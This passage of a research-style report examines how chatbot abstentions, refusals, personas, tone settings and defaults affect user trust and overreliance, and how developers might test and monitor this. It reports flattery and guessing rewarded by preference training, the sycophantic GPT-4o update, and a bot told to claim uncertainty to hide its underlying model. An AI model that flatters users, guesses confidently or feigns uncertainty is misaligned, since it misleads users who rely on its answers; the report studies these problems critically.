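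How well abstention works also depends on the request. Llama 3.1 405B's error rate stayed fairly steady from well-known subjects to obscure ones, because it abstained more on the obscure ones. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o made more errors as the subjects became more obscure. When Bang and colleagues asked for answers of at least a paragraph, Llama 3.1 405B declined only 9% of the time and Claude 3 Sonnet 7%. On average, Wikipedia supported just 57% of the checkable claims in each model's answers. These requests left out the most obscure subjects, which partly explains why the models declined so few, and an unsupported claim can still be true. But a user who has seen a model decline short questions it can't answer would be wrong to expect the same when asking for a longer answer.

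All of these models date from 2024, so their rates illustrate the trade-off but don't describe current chatbots. Newer models still seem to have the problem. Nahar and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark published in 2026, on which even frontier models did poorly at abstaining when a question had no answer.

### The implied truth effect

The closest precedent for the worry comes from warning labels on news. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began labeling some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Fact-checkers can review only a small share of what people post, so an unlabeled headline may have passed a check or never been checked. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether readers assume that unlabeled headlines have passed.

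In their first study, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, and the other saw the warning on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, unlabelled false headlines were rated 0.220 in the first group and 0.229 in the second, and true headlines 0.530 and 0.542. These small increases were about a third the size of the drop that the warning caused in the headlines that carried it (from 0.220 to 0.187). When the researchers asked some of the participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

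The second study asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. It used a much more obvious warning, a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. A third group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on three quarters of the true ones.

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | n/a | 16.1% | 13.7% |
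| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Adding the "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect. A missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked, and the share of people who took it to mean "verified" fell from 38% to 16%.

The readers who trusted unstamped headlines were being reasonable. With only "FALSE" stamps, each person saw 20 unstamped headlines, of which 16 (80%) were true, compared with half of all the headlines. The formula above gives the same figure for *p* = 0.5, *r* = 0 and *w* = 0.75. Pennycook and colleagues built a similar model and found that a rational reader should always believe unlabelled headlines somewhat more. But this also makes readers more likely to believe the false headlines that the checkers missed. On the estimates from these two studies, warnings do more harm than good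 if they reach fewer than about a quarter to a third of false headlines.

Good abstention, like well-placed hedging, gives users good reason to trust the remaining answers more, and as a side effect they should also put more trust in the few that are wrong. A policy refusal is less like a warning label than an abstention is, because a label is a judgment about whether something is true. The precedent therefore gives more reason to expect this added trust after abstentions than after policy refusals. In the second study, the researchers also told participants that fact-checkers had reviewed 75% of the headlines and explained what a missing stamp could mean, whereas chatbot users get no such explanation.

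*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes an AI tool that highlights fallacious passages in web pages. One participant in its study raised the same concern, that people may assume the text it doesn't highlight is fine.

### Answers from a chatbot that abstains

In February 2026, Nahar and colleagues looked for this effect in a chatbot. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow gum. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already written a right answer and a plausible wrong answer to each question, each two short sentences long. Participants clicked a button and watched a reply appear as if a chatbot were typing it.

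One group of participants saw no abstentions, two groups saw two, and two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the chatbot wrote only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence. In the other, it added that it couldn't find enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the remaining answers were right and half were wrong.

| Average rating out of 5 | No abstentions | Two | Two, explained | Four | Four, explained |
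|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of right answers | 3.98 | 3.86 | 3.89 | 3.92 | 3.91 |
| Accuracy of wrong answers | 3.06 | 3.06 | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.16 |
| Satisfaction with right answers | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.78 |
| Satisfaction with wrong answers | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
| Satisfaction with abstentions | n/a | 1.23 | 1.91 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

People did not rate the chatbot's answers as more accurate when it sometimes abstained. Their estimates of its confidence in its answers were not detectably higher either, although for wrong answers they were 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale (95% interval from just below zero to 7.3). Their overall opinion of the chatbot was about the same in all five groups.

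The experiment may have been too small to find an effect like the one for headlines. Converted to a five-point scale, the increase in Pennycook and colleagues' first study is about 0.045 points. A comparison between any two chatbot groups has a margin of error of about 0.18 points, so it could easily miss an increase four times as large. An effect as strong as the one in the second headline study would be easier to detect, but that study measured willingness to share, so its results can't be compared directly with the chatbot experiment's.

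Participants also had little reason to draw the inference. The abstentions replaced right and wrong answers equally often, so the accuracy of the rest stayed at 50%. Participants could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the wrong ones almost a point lower. Abstaining twice hardly makes a chatbot seem careful if it keeps making doubtful claims. Users of a real product that is right 95% of the time would see far fewer errors to contradict an impression of carefulness. The instructions also told participants that the study was about judging accuracy, which probably made them more vigilant than usual.

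A study of a simpler AI tool also found that abstaining had no detectable effect on trust. For *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) asked 108 people to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket, with suggestions from software. On ambiguous phrases, such as one asking for good quality from any brand, the software gave one group the right suggestion, gave another the wrong one and abstained for the third. All three groups found it about equally competent and trustworthy. But people labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly with right suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. Around half of those who received suggestions said these hadn't influenced them.

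The wrong suggestions therefore lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points, while the right ones raised it by only 7, an increase that could be due to chance. At those rates, a suggestion helps on average only if it has at least a 79% chance of being right. Withholding suggestions below that threshold would have helped users, apparently without reducing their trust in the software.

Other features do change how much people trust a system. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores raised trust in the model compared with showing no scores. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people trust the AI behind the answers more, although they trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other aids. Both features accompany the answer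 the user is reading, whereas an abstention concerns a different question, which may be why it has less influence.

### Satisfaction and the wish for a definite answer

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment liked right answers best, then wrong answers, then abstentions. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 when the chatbot rarely abstained, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 when it often abstained could be due to chance. Even when the chatbot rarely abstained and gave reasons, average satisfaction over all 18 replies was slightly lower than when it never abstained (3.21 against 3.38).

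This doesn't mean that people knowingly prefer falsehoods, because they were typically unsure about the wrong answers, rating their accuracy at about 3.1 out of five, and an answer that may be right can be useful. The satisfaction question was also about "the AI's answer", which is odd wording for a reply that contains no answer. After the session, most people agreed in principle that it is more ethical for an AI system to refuse than to risk giving false information (4.12 out of five on average).

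The researchers also measured need for cognitive closure, the desire for definite answers and dislike of ambiguity, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". They expected people who scored high to dislike abstentions more than others did, but the gap in satisfaction between answers and abstentions was almost the same regardless of score, at a little under two points. People who scored one standard deviation above the average did, however, rate the chatbot that never abstained 0.41 points higher overall than the ones that did, while people with average or low scores showed no detectable preference.

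People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 0.72 points more accurate than wrong ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. If a company offered an "always give me an answer" setting, the users most likely to choose it might be the ones least able to notice when an answer is wrong.

The reason a chatbot gives for abstaining can mislead users. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" suggests that the chatbot searched, and a user could conclude that it also searched before answering everything else. The explained abstentions didn't raise accuracy ratings in this experiment, but a developer should still use such wording only when the chatbot has searched. Otherwise, the chatbot could say "I don't know this one," which doesn't imply a search.

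### How to test policy refusals

The experiment can't show whether policy refusals make people trust other answers more, because all its explained refusals were abstentions rather than policy refusals. The unexplained refusals were ambiguous, but a user would be unlikely to suspect that a content rule prevented the chatbot from discussing brown sugar. The median session also lasted under 17 minutes, and participants rated answers without having to act on them. Because the questions came in random order, the researchers couldn't examine whether an abstention affected people's view of the next answer.

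A better test would give everyone the same 40 factual questions over several days, with the same 36 right answers and four wrong ones. Between these questions, two groups would send a few prewritten borderline requests, such as how to copy a key from a photograph. The chatbot would refuse these on policy grounds for one group and give harmless answers to the other. A third group would send ordinary requests instead, to show whether the borderline requests themselves affect trust. A fourth would also send ordinary requests, but the chatbot would say it didn't know the answers to a few extra factual questions, which would separate the effect of admitting ignorance from that of refusing on policy grounds.

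The researchers would count how many of the four wrong answers people adopted and how often they opened another source. If the first group adopted more wrong answers than the second and checked less, the policy refusals would have caused complacency. The refusals could instead annoy users and make them trust the chatbot less. Under the assumptions used earlier for tests of tone, detecting a rise in adoption from 40% to 45% would take about 730 people per group.

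The final questionnaire should ask what participants think the chatbot did before answering, as Pennycook and colleagues asked about missing labels. If many people say that it checked its facts, the researchers could add a version in which the chatbot explains that its refusals are about safety rules, not accuracy. Like the "TRUE" stamps, this would remove the ambiguity behind the inference.

### Why users' preferences reward guessing

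If people prefer a doubtful answer to none, training on their preferences will teach a model to guess. In Nahar and colleagues' data, a right answer earned about 3.8 points of satisfaction, a wrong one about 3.0, and an abstention 1.9 at best. A model with a chance *p* of being right can therefore expect about

3.0 + 0.8*p*

points for guessing. That is more than 1.9 even when *p* is zero, so a model trained only to maximise these ratings would never abstain. Policy refusals face similar pressure, since users in Zheng and colleagues' survey preferred a full answer to every kind of refusal. Real training also uses other signals, and companies can instruct their raters to check facts, so the pressure in practice is probably weaker.

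Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also reward guessing. The obvious remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, guessing pays only when

*p* > *k* ÷ (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of three points, for example, answering is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. In the *HalluLens* results, which model scores best depends on the penalty. With no penalty, GPT-4o beats Llama 3.1 405B by 53 points to 32 per 100 questions, but with a penalty of one point, Llama wins by 20 to 9. With a penalty of three, both do worse than a model that never answers. As with the threshold for hedging, the right penalty depends on the product, so no single value suits a general-purpose chatbot.

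Developers could also show raters the correct answer before they rate a reply. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and lists of sources affected people's opinions of an answer, but not once people learned whether it was right. Raters who know the truth might likewise stop rewarding a confident guess over an honest "I don't know". This would cost more than asking for a quick preference, and it works only for questions with known answers.

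## Choosing defaults and checking them after release

Training on users' preferences rewards flattery and confident guesses, so a developer who wants to avoid these has to decide how its chatbot should behave and write that down. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents that do this. But a chatbot can depart from its developer's rules, and users can grow complacent even when it follows them, so the developer also has to keep checking the chatbot's behavior and users' reliance on it after release.

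### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists of rules and defaults, many with examples of good and bad replies. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) relies more on explaining the company's reasons and leaves more to the model's judgement. This table compares the constitution with the October 2025 version of the Spec.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
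|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Be supportive, but don't escalate emotional closeness | Care about the user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic |
| Flattery | Don't change a factual answer to agree with the user | Don't flatter, and give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome |
| Dependence | Don't undermine the user's relationships with people | Encourage only the kind of reliance that the user would endorse on reflection |
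| Candour | No white lies, but explicit instructions can override the honesty default | No white lies, and almost no exceptions to honesty |

Both companies see warmth and candour as compatible. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has cheated on their girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. OpenAI rejects a reply in which the chatbot promises forgiveness to anyone who is truly sorry. It accepts one in which the chatbot is sympathetic, admits that it can't predict what she will do, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust.

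On dependence, OpenAI is mainly concerned with relationships. If a user feels lonely, the chatbot is allowed to offer to talk, but not to say it wishes it could hold them. Anthropic's test also covers ordinary tasks. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn programming, while a student may want to learn and regret having the chatbot do the work. Anthropic's test is more relevant to complacency, but it is hard to apply because a chatbot rarely knows what the user would endorse.

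The companies differ most on candour. In OpenAI's example, a company tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks Fred about this, OpenAI accepts the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Anthropic also lets companies rename Claude and keep the underlying model secret, but it doesn't want Claude to deny being Claude. Fred's reply makes it harder for users to judge the bot's other answers, because "I'm not sure" should mean that the bot is unsure.

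OpenAI also ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Users in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, however, liked wrong answers better than none. The ranking doesn't settle when a model should answer, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than none, and OpenAI gives only the order. OpenAI's rule of thumb that the model should mention its uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does is more useful here.

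According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Spec again in August 2026 to clarify how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and to add a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

### Why written rules are not enough

OpenAI gives its rules different levels of authority. Nobody can override the rule on human relationships. Users can change the tone just by how they write, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) requires explicit instructions for changes to truthfulness and objectivity. The company doesn't want these to "quietly drift based on vibes".

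This distinction is sensible, but a model may not be able to maintain it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, even instructing a model to be warm sometimes made it less accurate. Someone who asks a chatbot for a friendlier tone might therefore also get less reliable facts.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the Spec. The company usually writes it to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour or fail to cover a situation that comes up later. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example, since OpenAI's rules already discouraged flattery.

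OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. These can show whether a model roughly follows each rule. They are less likely to show that a new model agrees with 6% of users' wrong beliefs when the old one agreed with 4%, because detecting that difference takes hundreds of examples of that one behaviour.

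### Letting users choose a personality

By January 2026, ChatGPT's settings let users choose a base style and tone and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use, according to OpenAI. Anthropic has offered preset writing styles for Claude, such as concise and explanatory, since 2024. Companion apps such as Replika go further. Triantoro points out in *AIs have 'personalities'* that companion apps sell warmth, while it stays in the background in customer-service bots.

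There is a good case for letting users choose a chatbot's tone. Some people in the experiments on warmth found a cheerful chatbot irritating and trusted it less, and others may need a friendlier tone before they accept correct answers. A tone setting also reminds users that the company designed the chatbot's tone. Someone who has just turned up the warmth may be less likely to take the next compliment as a sincere opinion.

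People may choose the style that makes them check a chatbot's answers least. In Takayanagi and colleagues' small study, participants were more eager to reuse the extroverted financial adviser, although they had ranked shares no better with it. Experience may not correct such choices. Triantoro describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which people followed an AI's right advice about 93% of the time and its wrong advice nearly 80% of the time. People who accept right and wrong advice at such similar rates are unlikely to notice that one personality makes them more careless than another. Triantoro also notes that users can now build their own personas but get little guidance on which styles serve them well over time.

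A company can't measure the effect of a personality by comparing the people who chose it with everyone else, because they may have been more trusting to begin with. It could instead show a random half of users a message about the setting. Suppose that 25% of those who see the message switch to the friendly style, compared with 5% of the others, and that overreliance is 1 percentage point higher in the first group. The message changed the style of only 20% of the group, so the effect on those people is about

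1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 percentage points

This assumes that the message affects reliance only by getting people to switch styles. It also requires a large sample, because the 80% whose style didn't change dilute the difference.

Menus also give developers more versions of a chatbot to test. Eight base styles with three levels each of warmth and emoji use make 72 combinations. A developer could test the default, the most extreme combinations and a random selection of the rest. It could also limit the settings to greetings, emojis and formality, so that they don't change corrections, hedges or warnings. Users who want blunter corrections could still ask for them.

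### What is known about defaults

Many users probably never open the settings menu, though there is little public evidence on how many. The best clue comes from a different setting, the choice of model. Few of OpenAI's free users seem to have chosen its slower reasoning models for themselves. In August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using those models on a given day, and that the share rose to 7% after GPT-5 began choosing between quick and slow replies automatically.

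In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults outside AI and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was the default. The effect was stronger when people took the default as a recommendation. Chatbot users might similarly assume that the company judged its default tone to be the safest, when it may only have been the most popular.

After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". That default changes often. OpenAI announced these changes to its everyday models within about four months of 2026:

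| Date | Change to the default style |
|---|---|
| 22 January | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
| 16 March | Fewer teasers such as "If you want…" |
| 28 May | Easier to read and more natural, with fewer overly long replies |

Each change may be an improvement, but a January study of ChatGPT's tone might not describe the product in June. The change on 3 March matters most for overreliance, because removing caveats helps users when an answer is right but takes away a warning when it is wrong. A developer making such a change should count caveats on right and wrong answers separately, before and after the change.

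### Personas that prompt checking

A chatbot's persona could in principle encourage people to check its answers. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave 57 people a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One version was friendly, with humour, emojis and informal wording, and the other was scientific, with technical terms and statistics. The factual content was the same in both. One of the three replies contained an error, and every reply linked to two pages with accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer.

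Both agents pointed people to the links, but 38 of the 57 participants opened none. Degachi and colleagues report that people loaded source pages more often with the friendly agent (p = .007), although they didn't click on more distinct links. The persona had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the agent, how much they trusted it, how many questions they got right or how satisfied they were (7.8 for the friendly agent and 7.6 for the scientific one, on an 11-point scale).

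This is weak evidence that friendliness encourages checking. Four participants each loaded source pages more than 20 times, so they account for at least two fifths of all page loads. The analysis used a Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its mean. Here the variance was 16 times the mean before adjusting for anything else, and with counts this uneven, the method can easily make a chance difference look significant. The regression also had 18 coefficients for 57 people, and the persona coefficient applies to one reference group, not the average participant.

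Participants with low health literacy (the ability to find and use health information) clicked on more links with the scientific agent, but there were only 17 of them, split between two personas. Degachi and colleagues suggest that they may have found its replies hard to understand and looked for help. They propose that a chatbot for such users could be warm when it is confident and colder when it isn't. But users would have to guess what the change in manner meant, which they wouldn't have to do if the chatbot said "I'm not sure about this."

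Developers can also find it hard to create the persona they intend. When the researchers first tested their scripts on 70 people, the scientific version didn't come across as detectably more scientific than the friendly one, so they rewrote both and tested them on another 70. Triantoro distinguishes between the personality that developers design and the one that users perceive, and only the perceived personality can affect whether users check the chatbot's answers.

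Participants' comments suggest why so few opened a link. Some use a chatbot to get all their information in one place, and some trusted the answer more because it had links, even though they didn't open them. A persona that politely mentions its sources may therefore increase users' trust more than it increases their checking. Degachi and colleagues recommend making links easier to use, for example by showing a snippet of the source when the user hovers over one.

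### Making users think first

Stronger measures change what users have to do, as Liao and Sundar's mandatory verification button did. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion about food. Some participants had to decide for themselves first, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but the designs that reduced it most tended to get the worst ratings. The AI wasn't a chatbot, so the size of the effect may be different for chatbots.

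In a school trial by Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting one by 127%. Compared with students who had used neither, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI, and those who had received hints scored about the same. The trial shows that a chatbot that makes people do some of the thinking can be more useful to them even during practice. It measured learning, so it doesn't show whether the hints made students better at spotting the chatbot's errors.

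Most users aren't students, and many would resent a quiz before every answer. A developer can estimate whether a prompt is worth the time it takes. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* is the share of errors that users catch only because of the prompt, *H* is the time that an accepted error wastes and *t* is the average time the prompt adds to each answer, including any extra checking, then the prompt saves time when

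*e* × *c* × *H* > *t*

Suppose a prompt to check the answer adds ten seconds per answer and leads users to catch one more error in ten, and each error they accept wastes an hour. If 5% of answers are wrong, the prompt saves an average of 0.05 × 0.1 × 3,600 = 18 seconds per answer, more than the ten it adds. If only 1% are wrong, it saves less than four seconds. An accurate chatbot should therefore prompt users only when its answer is unusually doubtful or a mistake would be unusually serious. Users are probably also less likely to ignore prompts they rarely see.

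### Four weeks with a chatbot

Most experiments on style last less than an hour, and Degachi and colleagues' took 18 minutes on average. People in such short sessions are still getting to know the chatbot, while a regular user may have stopped thinking about whether to check its answers. OpenAI partly blamed the GPT-4o incident on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

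In the best-known longer trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject. The engaging voice was more expressive than the neutral one in both intonation and content.

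After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who used text (regression coefficients of −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one). Emotional dependence here means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed without it, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. Personal conversations led to slightly less dependence than open-ended ones (−0.06) but slightly more loneliness. Many people would expect an expressive voice and intimate subjects to cause attachment, so these results are a good reason not to rely on guesses.

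The advantages of voice shrank among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of problematic use than heavy users of text. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign people different amounts of time, so loneliness may have led people to chat more.

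The study had no group without a chatbot, so the small average falls in loneliness and socialising over the four weeks could have come from holidays or the season. The text group used ChatGPT's default behaviour, while both voice groups had special instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of voice. People used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, only just above the required minimum, which suggests many were completing an assignment rather than forming a habit.

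Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, but not how many wrong answers people accepted or how often they checked. The trial therefore can't show whether people came to over-trust the chatbot's facts. Someone can miss a chatbot when it is unavailable and still look up everything it tells them about tax. In exploratory analyses, people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it, but this is a correlation, and it relies on a trust rating rather than on whether people checked answers.

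A similar trial of complacency would give people real tasks over the same 28 days and insert one or two harmless errors a week. If the warm and neutral groups caught the same number of errors in the first week but different numbers in the fourth, short experiments would have missed the effect.

### Testing a persona outside its training

A persona that passes its tests may behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right replies in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations.

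A developer who trains a chatbot to disagree kindly, using short conversations in English, should also test it in contexts the training left out: long conversations, other languages, voice, uploaded documents and tasks in which the chatbot acts for the user. If the chatbot gives in to wrong beliefs in 2% of short conversations and 15% of long ones, and only a tenth of the test conversations are long, the average is 3.3%, which hides the problem in long conversations. The developer should therefore report results for each context separately and base the release decision on the worst result that matters to users.

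### The legal duty

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and stay aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The duty covers uses such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. It doesn't cover a general chatbot merely because people over-trust it. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a tone, but a company whose hiring assistant presents every ranking with cheerful certainty could find it harder to argue that it enables recruiters to resist automation bias.

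### Monitoring after release

Companies already monitor some kinds of harm closely. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated tools had detected an increase in flagged content. The version was meant to improve the length of replies, and OpenAI could catch the side effect because it was already counting flags. A company that doesn't count how often users check the chatbot's answers won't get a similar warning if they become complacent.

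The popularity of a chatbot's replies is a poor measure of whether users over-trust it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* attributes GPT-4o's flattery to thumbs-up data, and a company that trains on one signal needs a different one to detect when the training has gone wrong.

A company can't ethically plant errors in the answers it gives real users without their consent, but it can study the errors that occur anyway. Experts could grade a random sample of answers, and the company could then check whether users opened a source, questioned the answer or carried on. To measure over-trust more directly, it could pay volunteers to use the product normally and complete a short task each month with a few planted errors, which it would correct afterwards.

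When the company changes the default style, it should keep a random share of users on the old one for several weeks. Otherwise, a news story about AI mistakes could change how often people check answers, and the company might attribute the change to the new tone. Large products have plenty of data for this comparison. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9% in the share of answers whose sources people open takes about 13,500 answers per style, by the formula used earlier for tests of tone. It takes several times that if many of the answers come from the same people.

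A fall in checking isn't always a bad sign, because users should check less when a model improves enough. But if a new model cuts the error rate from 8% to 4%, users should check as much as before, because 4% is still above the one in thirty (about 3.3%) at which checking became worthwhile in the earlier example. Halving their checking would be a mistake, even though it matches the fall in errors.

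A chatbot's error rate can also change while its style stays the same. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long one of its models spent thinking, because users preferred faster replies. It accidentally shortened the "Extended" setting too and didn't restore it until 4 February. People who had chosen longer thinking for difficult questions may have received less reliable answers for more than three weeks, without any change in tone to alert them. A company should therefore rerun its accuracy tests after every change, not only those to personality.

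It should also decide in advance how large a change in each signal requires action, before anyone has a reason to explain a bad result away.

| Signal | Change it should trigger |
|---|---|
| Users of a new style question fewer wrong answers than users of the old one | Restore the old style while testing which feature caused the fall |
| Approval rises but graded accuracy falls | Stop training on approval and run the sycophancy tests again |
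| Fewer wrong answers carry a hedge after an update | Restore hedges where the model is least certain |
| Volunteers catch fewer planted errors each month | Add a prompt to check on high-risk answers and make sources easier to open |
| A personality setting increases overreliance in a randomised comparison | Rewrite the setting, or remove it for subjects such as medicine and law |
| More users reword a request after a refusal | Look for false alarms and explain the refusals better |
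| Heavy users report needing the chatbot or seeing less of other people | Remove wording that suggests a close relationship and encourage contact with others |
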